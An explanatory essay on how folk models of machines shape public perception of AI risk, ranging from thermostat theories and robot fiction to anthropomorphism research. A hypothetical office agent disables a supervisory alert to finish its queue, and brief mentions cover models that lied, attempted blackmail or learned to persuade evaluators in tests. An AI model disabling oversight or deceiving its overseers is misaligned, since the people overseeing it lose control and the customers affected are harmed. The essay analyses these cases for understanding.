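# How folk models of machine minds shape public risk perception of AI

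## What folk models are and what misalignment means

Folk models of machine minds are the everyday, mostly untaught ideas people use to predict and judge what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will do. Some people think of a machine as unfeeling and efficient. Others expect it to resent its makers and one day revolt, or to follow orders so literally that it does damage. Many regard AI as a tool with no mind. These ideas matter to public debate because most people who answer polls about AI, sit on juries or vote on laws have never seen how developers train an AI system. Anthropologists and psychologists studied folk models of simpler devices long before chatbots existed.

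AI researchers use the term misalignment for cases where an AI system pursues goals, or acts on dispositions, that its developers and users did not intend. This danger fits badly into folk models of machine minds. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that policymakers increasingly know about misuse, where a person does harm with an AI system, but are less aware of misalignment.

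### A wrong theory of the thermostat

In a classic study of a folk model, *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), Willett Kempton interviewed Michigan residents about their thermostats and found two theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the room near the setting. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat flows, as a tap controls water. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct. The furnace runs at a constant speed, so a very high setting makes it run longer but does not heat the room faster.

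The clearest valve theorist was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties who compared the thermostat dial to a car's gas pedal. He said that in a cold house he might turn it up high to get a lot of hot air quickly, then turn it down again. He also thought the person at the dial had to keep the temperature steady by balancing the heat coming in against the heat leaking out. This theory leads people to set the dial too high, adjust it far more often than necessary, and waste fuel whenever they forget to turn it back down. Kempton saw this pattern in automatic recordings from a New Jersey townhouse where somebody changed the setting at least hourly while awake. However, he had not interviewed that household, and he acknowledged that a disagreement over the right temperature could produce the same record.

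Estimates of how common the valve theory is remain rough. Kempton estimated from small samples that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of it. Two of the 12 people in his detailed interviews described the full theory, and at least three more described part of it. In a Welsh study he cites, 62% of residents in 38 new houses believed that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house sooner. Later British research, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, also found householders with distinct and inaccurate models of their heating, though not all fitted Kempton's two types.

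The valve theory survives because it works well enough. People who hold it turn the heating up on colder days, which is sensible in a draughty house, and they correctly expect a higher setting to burn more fuel, though not for the reason they think. Even the feedback theory, which is more accurate, can lead to mistakes. One woman told Kempton that her husband saw no point in turning the thermostat down at night, since the furnace would have to heat everything up again in the morning. He was wrong because he applied the feedback theory without a theory of how houses lose heat.

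Folk models are also hard to correct. Three people told Kempton they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk their husband or wife out of the valve theory. During his interview, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace came on by itself at night. Seven months later, he said he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits. Kempton argues that the spouses failed because they passed on a single belief when they needed to replace a whole theory that served its holders well and that they hardly knew they had.

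### Stereotypes, metaphors, frames and expert theories

Kempton calls such theories "folk" because a social group shares them and because people pick them up from daily life or from one another. They count as theories because they apply to many similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. A stereotype, such as "robots are cold", assigns traits to every member of a category but leaves open what a particular robot will do. Two people who share the stereotype that AI is cold can therefore hold different folk models of what happens when someone tries to switch it off. One expects the machine to comply because it does not care, while the other expects it to resist because no sympathy holds it back.

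People often build folk models from metaphors. Bill based his theory of the dial on a gas pedal. The feedback theory also rests on a metaphor. Kempton inferred from remarks about the thermostat "feeling it is too cold" that people picture a little person inside with a switch. Here, the folk model closer to the engineers' account is the one that involves anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Whether anthropomorphism helps or hurts depends on which predictions people draw from it.

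A frame is part of the message. For example, a journalist may frame AI as an arms race or as a product-safety problem, and each reader then interprets that frame using whatever folk model they already have.

Folk and expert theories are harder to separate than Kempton's contrast suggests. He reserves expert theory for specialists, who learn it from scientific literature or controlled experiments. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) argues that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the speaker's sophistication, so a researcher can hold a technical account and an informal one at the same time. His example is "stochastic parrots", a nickname for language models, the systems behind chatbots. The phrase began as shorthand for a broad critique of the models' scale, their data and the harms of human-like text, but people then reused it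 as a complete account of what the models are. Lin thinks talk of emergent minds makes the same mistake of treating one real feature of the technology as the whole.

### Why so much rests on folk models

Risk perception is people's own judgement of how likely and how bad a danger is, as distinct from expert estimates. Researchers usually study it with the psychometric model, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) made two patterns famous, dread and unfamiliarity. A hazard scores high on dread when people feel they cannot control it, see it as potentially catastrophic and deadly, and think its risks and benefits are unfairly shared. It scores high on unfamiliarity when it is new, people cannot observe it, its harm is delayed and science does not yet understand it well. Nuclear power scored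 high on both. When Slovic compared risk rankings of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters and college students put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' judgements stayed close to expected yearly deaths.

Researchers have since applied the method to AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares lay people with academic AI experts. It draws on a pattern seen with earlier technologies, which people tend to judge safer when they find them useful.

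Slovic's factors describe how people rate a hazard, but they don't explain how someone comes to rate a thing as uncontrollable without having seen it go out of control. People judge ladders and cars mostly from experience. To judge AI, a person needs some idea of what the system would do in a situation that has not arisen, and a folk model is usually the only source of one. Kempton noticed that when people could see a heating system operate, they chose the feedback theory on their own. People can't see how a language model works in the same way, because anyone who opens it finds billions of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, states that even developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviours a model will exhibit.

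Almost half of American adults had reported using chatbots by June 2026, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). But growing familiarity with AI may not correct people's folk models of it, just as using a thermostat every day did not correct the belief that it works like a valve.

### Misalignment, malice, malfunction and misuse

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a tendency of an AI system to act against people's intentions, values or norms. Depending on the context, these may be those of the developer, the user or society as a whole. They describe two ways misalignment can arise. In goal misspecification, developers or users give the system a goal that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better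 at finding correct answers. In goal misgeneralisation, the system generalises wrongly from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Misalignment does not require malice, a wish to do harm, and the agent in the coin example had no such wish. Bengio and colleagues list abilities that could help an AI system escape control, such as deception, and define them by observable outputs and effects, assuming nothing about consciousness. Malicious goals are possible in principle, and Musheno places them at the far end of a range that begins with ordinary errors. He puts the worst cases from staged tests in between, where models lied or attempted blackmail because it served some other goal. He adds that no study has shown a deployed frontier model to have lasting malign objectives.

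Malfunction is harder to separate from misalignment because official usage is broad. Bengio and colleagues apply the word to any failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended, which would make misalignment one kind of malfunction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also treats misalignment this way and calls failures without it "pure malfunction". This narrower sense is closer to ordinary speech, in which a malfunction is a bug or a broken part. A bug makes a system do its job badly, whereas a misaligned system may be very good at doing something nobody wanted.

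Misuse occurs when a person deliberately causes harm with an AI system that works as that person wants. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) sort risks partly by who has bad intent, because the remedies differ. They propose keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors to prevent misuse. For misalignment, they propose better oversight during training and, in case that fails, treating the AI system as an untrusted insider. When a system causes harm without realising it, they call this a mistake and leave it to ordinary safety engineering. They also describe structural risks, which are harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems.

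They define a misaligned system as one that "knowingly" acts against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias that works like an instinct and cases where training has taught the model that a harmful action is good. They also call the misaligned AI an "adversary". A lay reader could easily take these words to imply malice, which the definition does not require.

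### One office agent, four readings

Suppose an insurance office has 4,000 unprocessed claims, and a manager tells an AI agent to clear the backlog by Monday. The agent is a program built on a language model, and it can open files, send messages and change settings. The office has an alert that pauses the agent and calls a supervisor whenever claims close unusually fast. On Saturday night the agent switches the alert off and keeps processing claims. By Monday the backlog is gone, and several hundred customers have received wrong decisions.

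Someone who suspects malice concludes that the agent wanted to be rid of its supervisors. They blame the AI itself, and the obvious remedy to them is to remove it and keep similar machines away from anything important. Retraining seems pointless to them because a hostile mind might just hide its hostility better.

If this is misuse, the manager is to blame. Perhaps he knew the alert would slow the work down and told the agent to get rid of it. The office should then discipline him and restrict who can give such orders, and the developer should train the agent to refuse them.

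If the cause was a malfunction, the software firm that connected the agent to the office's systems would probably be at fault. The clean-up routine might have treated the alert as one of the old notifications attached to each claim and deleted it with them. The firm would then find the bug and issue a patch.

On the misalignment reading, the agent switched off the alert because of what it learned in training, not because of a malfunction or an instruction. Training rewarded it for finishing tasks and rarely penalized it for removing obstacles. The alert kept the agent from clearing its queue, so switching it off became an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it serves another goal. Responsibility falls mainly on the company that trained the model and whose tests missed this tendency to remove obstacles. A patch that protects only this alert would leave the tendency in place, and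 the agent could next bypass a spending limit or an approval form. The developer has to change the training and test the agent under pressure. Meanwhile, the office should move the alert out of the agent's reach.

Investigators could tell these readings apart with some work. The manager's messages would reveal misuse, and engineers could reproduce a bug. If the agent wrote in its reasoning that the supervisor wanted the pause, that would point to misalignment in Shah and colleagues' sense. They would call it a mistake if the agent took the alert for clutter. Malice and misalignment are the hardest to tell apart because both would lead the agent to disable the alert. One test is to give the agent a task that the alert does not obstruct. An agent that only wants to finish its work should then leave the alert alone, but a hostile one would still have a reason to disable it.

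Most people judge such cases without an investigation. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 participants a similar story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and the system decides by itself to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45. In a second study, some participants read a version in which the user had ordered the hacking, and they gave the AI 47 and the user 87. So people do notice who chose the harmful means. But when Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants saw the user as less of a cause and did not lower their rating of the AI. Blaming the AI heavily directs attention to the machine and away from its training, though it does not prove that participants thought the AI was malicious.

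That has practical consequences, because a court cannot make an AI system pay. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault in accidents involving AI, including a loss of data, and 36% assigned some to the AI. The experimenters then explained that the system is not a legal person and had the jurors divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed it. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. Folk models may partly explain why people assign blame differently. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, found that users' explanations of the system influenced whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves.

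This raises three questions. The first is whether people get their models of machine minds from fiction, from news or from using the machines. The second is whether people hold the models that commentators attribute to them. Psychologists study this by asking how much agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel) people see in AI, or how much warmth (good intentions) and competence (the ability to carry them out). Direct questions can miss a lot, since Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats while holding a detailed theory of them. The third question is how these models affect judgement. Someone who pictures AI as a rebel or a mere tool may misread the office agent, and framing experiments can test whether describing the risk differently would change that reading.

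## Where the image of the cold, efficient machine comes from

People who call a machine "coldly efficient" may mean that it has no feelings, that it reasons without emotion, that it is indifferent to what happens to people, or that it follows orders to the letter, even when the person who gave them would plainly want it to stop. Fiction often gives all four traits to one character, so they can look like a single trait. In ordinary life they can easily occur separately. A surgeon may reason without emotion during an operation and still care a great deal about the patient, while a swindler with strong passions may care nothing for his victims.

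Each idea has its own history, and much of that history took place before anyone built a computer.

### Automata before they were cold

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2018) recount in *The automaton chronicles* that arguably the oldest known story of something like AI is in Homer's *Iliad*, from the eighth century BC. Hephaestus, the god of metalworking, makes golden handmaidens to help him in his forge. Homer gives them speech, strength and "understanding in their hearts", so they are hardly cold. Talos, a bronze giant in the *Argonautica* (third century BC), looks more like a modern killer robot, but he is a guard who throws boulders at invaders of Crete. Cave and Dihal think such stories mostly expressed simple hopes for a servant who always obeys or a soldier who never tires.

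In those stories obedience is a virtue. The worry that something might obey too exactly owes more to tales of magic. In Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), an apprentice enchants a broom to carry water but forgets the word that stops it, and the broom keeps doing just what he asked until the house floods. Computers later gave this idea a technical basis, because a conventional program runs as written, whatever the programmer meant.

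Medieval and early modern Europeans did fear automata, though for other reasons. Western craftsmen had lost the skill of making them, while Byzantine and Arab engineers had preserved it, so Westerners associated automata with an "infidel" East. Scholars such as Roger Bacon were rumoured to have a bronze head that could answer any question. These stories end with the head's destruction, and Cave and Dihal read them as warnings against taking a power that no mortal should have.

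One legend is about René Descartes, the philosopher who described living things as machines. After his five-year-old daughter Francine died, he supposedly had a clockwork copy of her made and took it in a trunk on a voyage to Sweden. Sailors forced the trunk open, the mechanical child sat up, and they threw it overboard. The story is probably untrue, but it shows that people found such a machine horrible because it seemed alive.

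By the late eighteenth century, people also feared being fooled. Wolfgang von Kempelen's chess-playing Mechanical Turk, first shown in 1770, had a person hidden inside, and audiences could not work out the trick.

### Heart against mechanism

Romantic writers contrasted machines with human feeling. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman" (1816), a student named Nathanael falls in love with Olimpia, who he believes has a deep soul. She turns out to be an automaton, and the affair ends in madness and suicide. Earlier in the story, when his sensible fiancée, Clara, tells him to burn a gloomy poem he wrote, he shouts that she is a lifeless automaton.

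In his essay "Signs of the Times" (1829), Thomas Carlyle complained that men had "grown mechanical in head and in heart". Charles Dickens based a character on the same complaint in *Hard Times* (1854), where Thomas Gradgrind runs a school on facts and arithmetic and has no time for fancy or affection. Both writers used the cold machine to describe people. The image probably gets much of its indifference from those people, since a steam loom, unlike a mill owner, cannot neglect anyone. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a similar point about present-day fears. He tells Maddie Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, that people who expect AI to turn on humanity are attributing to it the "growth-at-all-costs" values of start-up founders.

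All four ideas appear in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Its robots are made of artificial flesh, with tissue mixed like dough and nerves and veins spun in a mill. According to Domin, the factory's director, the engineer young Rossum noticed that people feel happiness, play the violin and like to go for walks, but need none of this to weave or calculate. Domin says the best worker is the cheapest, "the one that has the least needs", so Rossum left out everything the robots did not need for work.

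Coldness in the play is therefore a way to cut costs. To show that it works, Domin orders a robot named Marius to take the typist, Sulla, away to be cut open. Sulla is willing to go because she does not understand dying, and Marius has no concept of pity. The scene, which lasts about a minute on stage, presents the workers as unfeeling and perfectly obedient.

Čapek also gives a reason to doubt that unfeeling workers are efficient. Because the robots feel almost no pain, they push their hands into machinery and smash their own heads, so the factory's head of research, Dr Gall, is developing pain nerves "for good industrial reasons". The robots also don't need hatred to kill on a huge scale. A newspaper reports that robot soldiers in the Balkans have massacred more than 700,000 people on their commander's orders. Helena points out that people gave those orders, which would make the massacre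 a case of misuse.

### Electronic brains

The "efficient" half of the image extended to electronic computers in February 1946, when the US Army and engineers at the University of Pennsylvania showed reporters the 30-ton ENIAC. Dianne Martin's *ENIAC* (1995) describes how the machine added 5,000 numbers in one second, before the reporters had looked up. It then calculated the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds, ten seconds less than the shell's flight would have taken. Human computers, mostly women with college degrees, needed three days for the same job.

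Martin analysed the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947. Writers repeatedly called ENIAC a brain, robot or human, as well as a calculator or computer. A Philadelphia paper said the "30-Ton Electronic Brain" thought faster than Einstein, and the *Los Alamos Times* called it a "mathematical Frankenstein" that made none of a man's mistakes. Editors passed over a group portrait of the eight men responsible for ENIAC and printed pictures of a huge room full of wires and lights, in which the people looked small and seemed to serve the machine.

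The engineers objected to the idea that the machines could think. The War Department cautioned that ENIAC did not replace original thinking. When the London *Times* used the phrase "An Electronic Brain", the British physicist D. R. Hartree wrote to the editor to complain. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors, told a high-school student that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic", and that a person had to decide which arithmetic it should do.

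The attributes Martin found most often were fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious, and heartlessness was not among them. Some of the coverage was affectionate, with one Philadelphia paper nicknaming the machine "Little Daisy". The press described the machine as superhumanly competent, so readers who also thought it cold must have got that idea elsewhere.

Martin argues that these headlines shaped how people saw computers for decades. She documents the headlines well, but her evidence for their effect is weaker. She relies on the headlines' resemblance to answers in opinion surveys taken from 1963 onwards, and by then people had also seen many cartoons and films about computers.

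Many of those cartoons were about losing one's job. In one, described in a Penn State article on the scholar Yood's research, an angry boss tells an employee that he isn't paid to think, since the firm has an electronic brain for that. According to Yood, comparing computers to brains helped people understand them but also made people anxious, because the electronic brain was faster and more efficient than their own. The business-machine industry responded with a publicity campaign that included testimony before Congress.

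Audiences laughed at the electronic brain too. In William Marchant's Broadway comedy *The Desk Set* (1955), women in an office fight back as soon as they learn that a computer may replace them. Ben Mangrum, in *What if computer history were a romantic comedy?*, argues that comedy helped people handle the incongruity of such a machine in a place built around human judgement. MGM's romantic comedy *The Honeymoon Machine* (1961), starring Steve McQueen, also featured a computer. Radar and jet engines came out of the same war but were not portrayed as characters. According to *The Rise and Demise of the Electronic Brain*, computers were different because films and television could show them as things that think and act.

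### The servant who revolts

Today's fictional machines also draw on a separate figure, the resentful servant. In *Enslaved Minds* (2020), Kanta Dihal interprets stories of robot uprisings in light of the long history of slave revolts. People have always dreamed of a life of ease, she argues, and those who achieved one did so by handing the work to an exploited underclass. Giving a machine muscle power raises no great moral problem, but giving it a mind does, because if slaves were right to rebel, an intelligent machine might be too. The rebel in such a story is a wronged person, and the audience may well take its side.

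The theme is much older than electronics. Resenha Crítica's review of *AI Narratives*, the book in which Dihal's chapter appeared, finds the artificial slave, or the superhuman servant in kinder versions, throughout the history the book covers. It quotes the historian E. R. Truitt, who sees the same desire for artificial servants in medieval stories of artificial beings that spy, guard boundaries and serve the powerful. Dihal's own cases include *R.U.R.* and the film *Blade Runner* (1982), whose rebels are replicants, artificial people built for labour in space. Unlike Čapek's Sulla, the replicants want to go on living, and they return to Earth because they will die soon and want their maker to give them more life.

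A being without feelings cannot resent being a servant. Domin relies on this when he laughs off the idea of a robot revolution and tells Helena she might more easily start one "among the nails and bobbins in the spinning mill".

Čapek seems to have noticed the problem, because his plot works around it. Helena begs Dr Gall to give the robots a soul, and he secretly raises what he calls their level of irritability to make them more like people. One altered robot, Radius, smashes the factory's moulds, refuses to work and announces, "I wish to be the master of people." When robots surround the house, Gall confesses that his robots stopped being machines, became aware of their strength and now hate mankind. By his account, the robots could revolt only because they were no longer cold.

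They still look and sound cold. Radius speaks in short, flat sentences. The robots outside the house stand in silence with identical blank faces. In a leaflet that reads like a management memo, they call on robots everywhere to exterminate mankind, spare the factories and railway lines, and then get back to work. Later films often gave machines the same combination of a rebel's motive and a mechanical manner.

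The two ancestors conflict only over whether the machine has feelings. A resentful rebel has them, but it can still reason calmly and be indifferent to its victims. A machine can also resist without resentment, as the office agent did when it switched off an alert to finish its queue. Confusing this with resentful resistance can distort arguments about AI risk.

Cave and Dihal also explain why writers keep returning to revolt without relying on feelings. They argue that people want machines that can serve as oracles, servants, soldiers and even lovers, and that such machines would need minds of their own. In their words, people want beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". In a lecture, Dihal adds that the qualities a machine would need to fulfil these hopes would also let it refuse.

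### Seven hard cases

The cold machine does not seem to be one coherent character, because four of the seven famous artificial beings below have some of its four traits but not all.

| Character | Unfeeling | Reasons without emotion | Indifferent to people | Obeys to the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankenstein's creature (1818) | No | No | No | No |
| The humanoids, "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Apparently | Yes | No | Yes, to their directive |
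| HAL 9000, *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Unclear | Appears to | Toward the crew, in the end | No |
| Colossus, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Apparently | Yes | To individuals | No |
| The Terminator, *The Terminator* (1984) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, to Skynet |
| Data, *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987) | For most of the series | Yes | No | No |
| Samantha, *Her* (2013) | No | No | No | No |

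Frankenstein's creature has almost nothing in common with the cold machine, though he is often cited as the first in this line. He reads Milton, longs for company and becomes violent after his maker and everyone else reject him. He says, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* points out that Mary Shelley's creature, like Čapek's robots, is a living organism and not a machine. Isaac Asimov, who wrote mostly about well-behaved robots, used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that a creation will destroy its maker, and blamed that fear on ignorance and superstition.

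Jack Williamson's humanoids harm people by caring for them too much. Their directive, quoted in a Kirkus review of *The Humanoids*, is "to serve and obey, and keep men from harm", and they enforce it so gently and thoroughly that they forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new. They perform brain surgery on people who remain unhappy. In an excerpt published by Galaxy Press, a shaken Mr Underhill assures a humanoid that he is perfectly happy and will not need the operation. The humanoids care about human welfare, at least as their directive defines it, but are indifferent to what people want. The word "indifferent" usually blurs this distinction. Williamson described the story as one in which the best possible machines, "designed with the best of intentions", become the ultimate horror.

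HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001*, speaks in a calm, polite voice and kills most of the crew. The film leaves open whether he has feelings. One astronaut tells a television interviewer that HAL acts as if he has genuine emotions, but that nobody can truthfully say whether he does. When the last survivor begins to disconnect him, HAL says he is afraid. The sequel, *2010* (1984), attributes his behaviour to secret orders that conflicted with his duty to report information accurately. Depending on which scene they remember, viewers could see HAL as a heartless machine, a frightened servant or a badly instructed computer.

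In *Colossus*, the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles so that no human error can start a war. The computer links up with its Soviet counterpart, fires missiles when the two governments cut the link, and then offers humanity peace under its absolute rule. It has no grievance to avenge. It plans to end famine and disease, and it has people shot when they get in its way. It stops obeying its builders but keeps a version of the purpose they gave it.

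The Terminator is the only character here with all four cold traits. A man sent back from the future to stop it warns that it feels no pity, remorse or fear. It follows the orders of Skynet, the defence network that turned on humanity, and does not itself rebel. Because the film shows a cold machine serving a rebellious one, audiences can come away believing in a single machine that is both.

Data, an android officer in *Star Trek*, has no emotions for most of the series, yet he is among the most considerate people on the ship. Samantha, the AI assistant in *Her*, has plenty of emotions and falls in love with her owner, but she breaks his heart by loving hundreds of other people at the same time and then leaving with the other AI systems. Going by these stories, a machine's lack of feeling is a poor guide to whether it will hurt anyone.

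### Four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

- People hope for much longer lives (immortality) and fear losing their identity in the process (inhumanity).
- They hope for a life free of work (ease) and fear becoming redundant (obsolescence).
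- They hope that AI will fulfil their desires (gratification) and fear that humans will become redundant to one another (alienation).
- They hope for power over others (dominance) and fear that AI will turn against them (uprising).

Each hope turns into its paired fear when people lose control of the machines. A machine that does all the work gives people ease as long as they decide what it does, but makes them obsolete once they don't. *R.U.R.* covers at least two of the pairs. Domin promises a world where nobody has to work, and ten years later people have stopped having children. One character says this is because the world no longer needs people. Governments also buy robot soldiers to gain dominance and end up facing an uprising.

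Coldness is not one of the four fears. An uncontrolled machine could make any of them come true, whether it was cold or affectionate, and Samantha, who is warm, is a fair example of alienation. The survey covers books, films and articles, so it does not measure how many people hold each fear. Cave and Dihal argue that such imaginings, even when far removed from real technology, can influence how people develop and regulate AI. Determining whether fiction changes what audiences believe requires other evidence.

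### What early surveys found

Robert Lee surveyed Americans about computers in 1963 and published the results in 1970. Their answers revealed two factors, or groups of statements that people tended to answer similarly. Lee called these the "beneficial tool" and "awesome thinking machine" views. The same person could hold both, as many people now do about chatbots.

Martin reproduces several statements from the "awesome" group. Respondents could agree that computers think as a human being does, that machines can be smarter than people, that there is no limit to what they can do, that they "stagger your imagination", and that "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening". These statements are all about the power or strangeness of computers, not whether they are unfeeling or indifferent, so the study cannot show that Americans in 1963 thought of computers as cold.

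In a later survey published by the magazine *Creative Computing* (1976), 80% of adults agreed that computers are best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks, but only 57% of young people did. The adults seemed to regard the computer as an ordinary tool. In *Toward Computers in Society*, David Ahl (1976) asked whether people saw the computer as "slave or dictator" and reported that most were remarkably optimistic about its benefits in areas such as education and law.

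Perry Morrison's 1981 Australian survey found a more worried public. Many respondents expected computers to take jobs and dehumanise life, and they were uneasy about how much control computers might have over them. "Dehumanise" is the closest these early surveys come to describing computers as cold, but it refers to what computers might do to people's lives, not what a computer is like inside.

Martin counts Morrison's survey among those showing that many people still saw computers as awesome thinking machines, but Morrison thought attitudes might have changed since Lee's study. Lee surveyed Americans and Morrison surveyed Australians nearly twenty years later, so it is hard to separate a change over time from a difference between the two countries. Martin and Morrison could both be right if people went on believing that computers think while their worries shifted to jobs and control.

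### Children decide that people are the ones who feel

While Morrison was questioning Australians, the sociologist Sherry Turkle was watching American children play with the first electronic toys. She observed and interviewed hundreds of children over about twenty years, a method she describes in *What Are We Thinking About When We Are Thinking About Computers?*. One toy, Merlin, played noughts and crosses. It usually played perfectly, but its makers had programmed it to make occasional mistakes, so a trick that won one game might fail in the next. Robert, seven, called it a cheater and threw it into the sand. Craig, six, objected that Merlin did not know whether it cheated and was not alive. Greg, eight, said that when Merlin cheated, it didn't know it was cheating. Jenny, six, found this silly, because "knowing is part of cheating".

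According to Turkle, earlier children had decided whether an object was alive by asking whether it moved on its own. Children who opened a computer toy found only a chip, a battery and some wires. With nothing mechanical to go on, they turned to psychology and argued about what the toy knew.

That changed what they thought was special about people. Children had traditionally compared people with pets, which have desires but cannot talk or reason. Now computers, which could reason, became the "nearest neighbours", as Turkle (1996) writes in *They Are Our Future*. Many children therefore decided that people were special because they could feel. David, aged 12, expected that computers as smart as people would do many of the jobs, while people would run the restaurants, taste the food, love each other and go to church.

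David, like young Rossum, separates feelings from useful work. Rossum removed feelings from the worker to make it cheaper, whereas David reserved feelings for people because machines had started to share everything else. If Turkle is right, a person can arrive at the idea of an unfeeling machine without any story about robots, by asking what is left for humans. But the children she studied were not quite as free of outside influence as she suggests, since *Star Wars* came out in 1977 and by the early 1980s millions of children knew its constantly worried robot, C-3PO.

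Turkle does not report how many children drew the line where David did, and the distinction did not last long. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007), she calls it "a fragile formulation". From 1997, American children looked after Tamagotchis, virtual creatures that died if nobody fed them, and soon afterwards Furbies, robotic toys that seemed to learn English. Children grew attached to these toys and described them as "sort of alive", partly because of how they imagined the toys felt about them. When a Furby broke, most children in one of her studies refused a replacement and wanted their own cured.

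Even showing children how a robot worked did little to change how they treated it. In 2001, Turkle and her colleagues introduced thirty children, aged 5 to 13, to Cog, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of its arms was broken, and the children tried to comfort it and wanted to sing and dance to cheer it up. Cog's main developer then spent half an hour showing each child how the robot tracked movement and imitated people, reducing it to a long list of instructions scrolling down a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for its attention again.

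## How people come to see a mind in a machine

The children tried to cheer up Cog, a humanoid robot with a broken arm, but adults will see a mind in much simpler things. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed college students a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They made the film by photographing cardboard shapes on a glass plate and moving them slightly between exposures.

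The first 34 viewers were told to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, and even she eventually called the large triangle "he". The others described living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, who hides in a house and then escapes with the one she prefers.

Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as people and asked what each was like. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, mean, a bully or something similar, usually even when they thought the smaller shapes had started the fight by teasing it. Because this group was told to see people, the first group is better evidence that viewers see characters without prompting, but the second shows how much they agreed about the triangle's character. Viewers seem to have agreed because of the movements,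 since the large triangle hit the small one more often and drove it back against a wall. When 44 more students watched the film backwards, nearly all still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more.

Viewers gave the shapes feelings as well as plans. Nearly everyone in the second group said the large triangle broke the house because it was furious that the others had escaped. Heider and Simmel themselves wrote that the shapes "fight" and "chase", because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. People have the same practical reason to talk this way about AI. Saying that the office agent wanted to clear its queue is much shorter than describing its training, and it lets people predict fairly well what the agent will do next. But a listener who also imagines that the agent was angry about the alert is mistaken.

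### Three reasons to see a person

Anthropomorphism varies a good deal between people and situations. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) explains this variation by three factors: how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, how much someone needs to understand and predict the thing, and how much they want company.

People know their own minds best, and other people's next best, so they start from these when guessing what something unfamiliar is like inside. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review that applies this theory to children's use of voice assistants, calls these two kinds of knowledge egocentric and homocentric. A chatbot has no face, but it writes fluent sentences, says "I" and apologises for its mistakes. Until recently, anyone who received a message like that could assume a person had written it.

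The need to predict matters most when something behaves erratically. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested this in five studies in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* and found that people anthropomorphised more when a nonhuman agent seemed less predictable or when they had more reason to master it. A calculator gives the same answer every time, so people have little reason to think it has moods. A chatbot may handle a request well one day and badly the next, and a user who can't see why may decide that it is being lazy. Robert reasoned similarly when he called the toy Merlin a cheater.

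The desire for company helps explain why people become attached to companion chatbots such as Replika, which reply at any hour, however often a user wants to talk about a bad day. According to the theory, a lonely user should attribute more human qualities to the chatbot than a user with a full social life would, even if both receive the same replies.

Whether a user sees a mind in a chatbot can also change from one hour to the next. A programmer testing a chatbot's code has little need for company and can easily find out whether the code works. She may treat the chatbot as a tool all afternoon, until it deletes a file and she asks it what it was thinking.

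### Thinking without feeling

The three factors explain when people see a mind in something, but not why they attribute a temper to a cardboard triangle and expect a robot to have none. To explain this difference, psychologists had to ask what kinds of mind people distinguish.

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked website visitors to compare 13 characters in pairs. The characters included a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a fetus, a baby, several adults, a dead woman, God, the respondent and a robot named Kismet. Each survey asked one question about all 78 pairs, such as which character was more able to feel pain. Eighteen surveys covered mental capacities, and six covered personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. The analysis used 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

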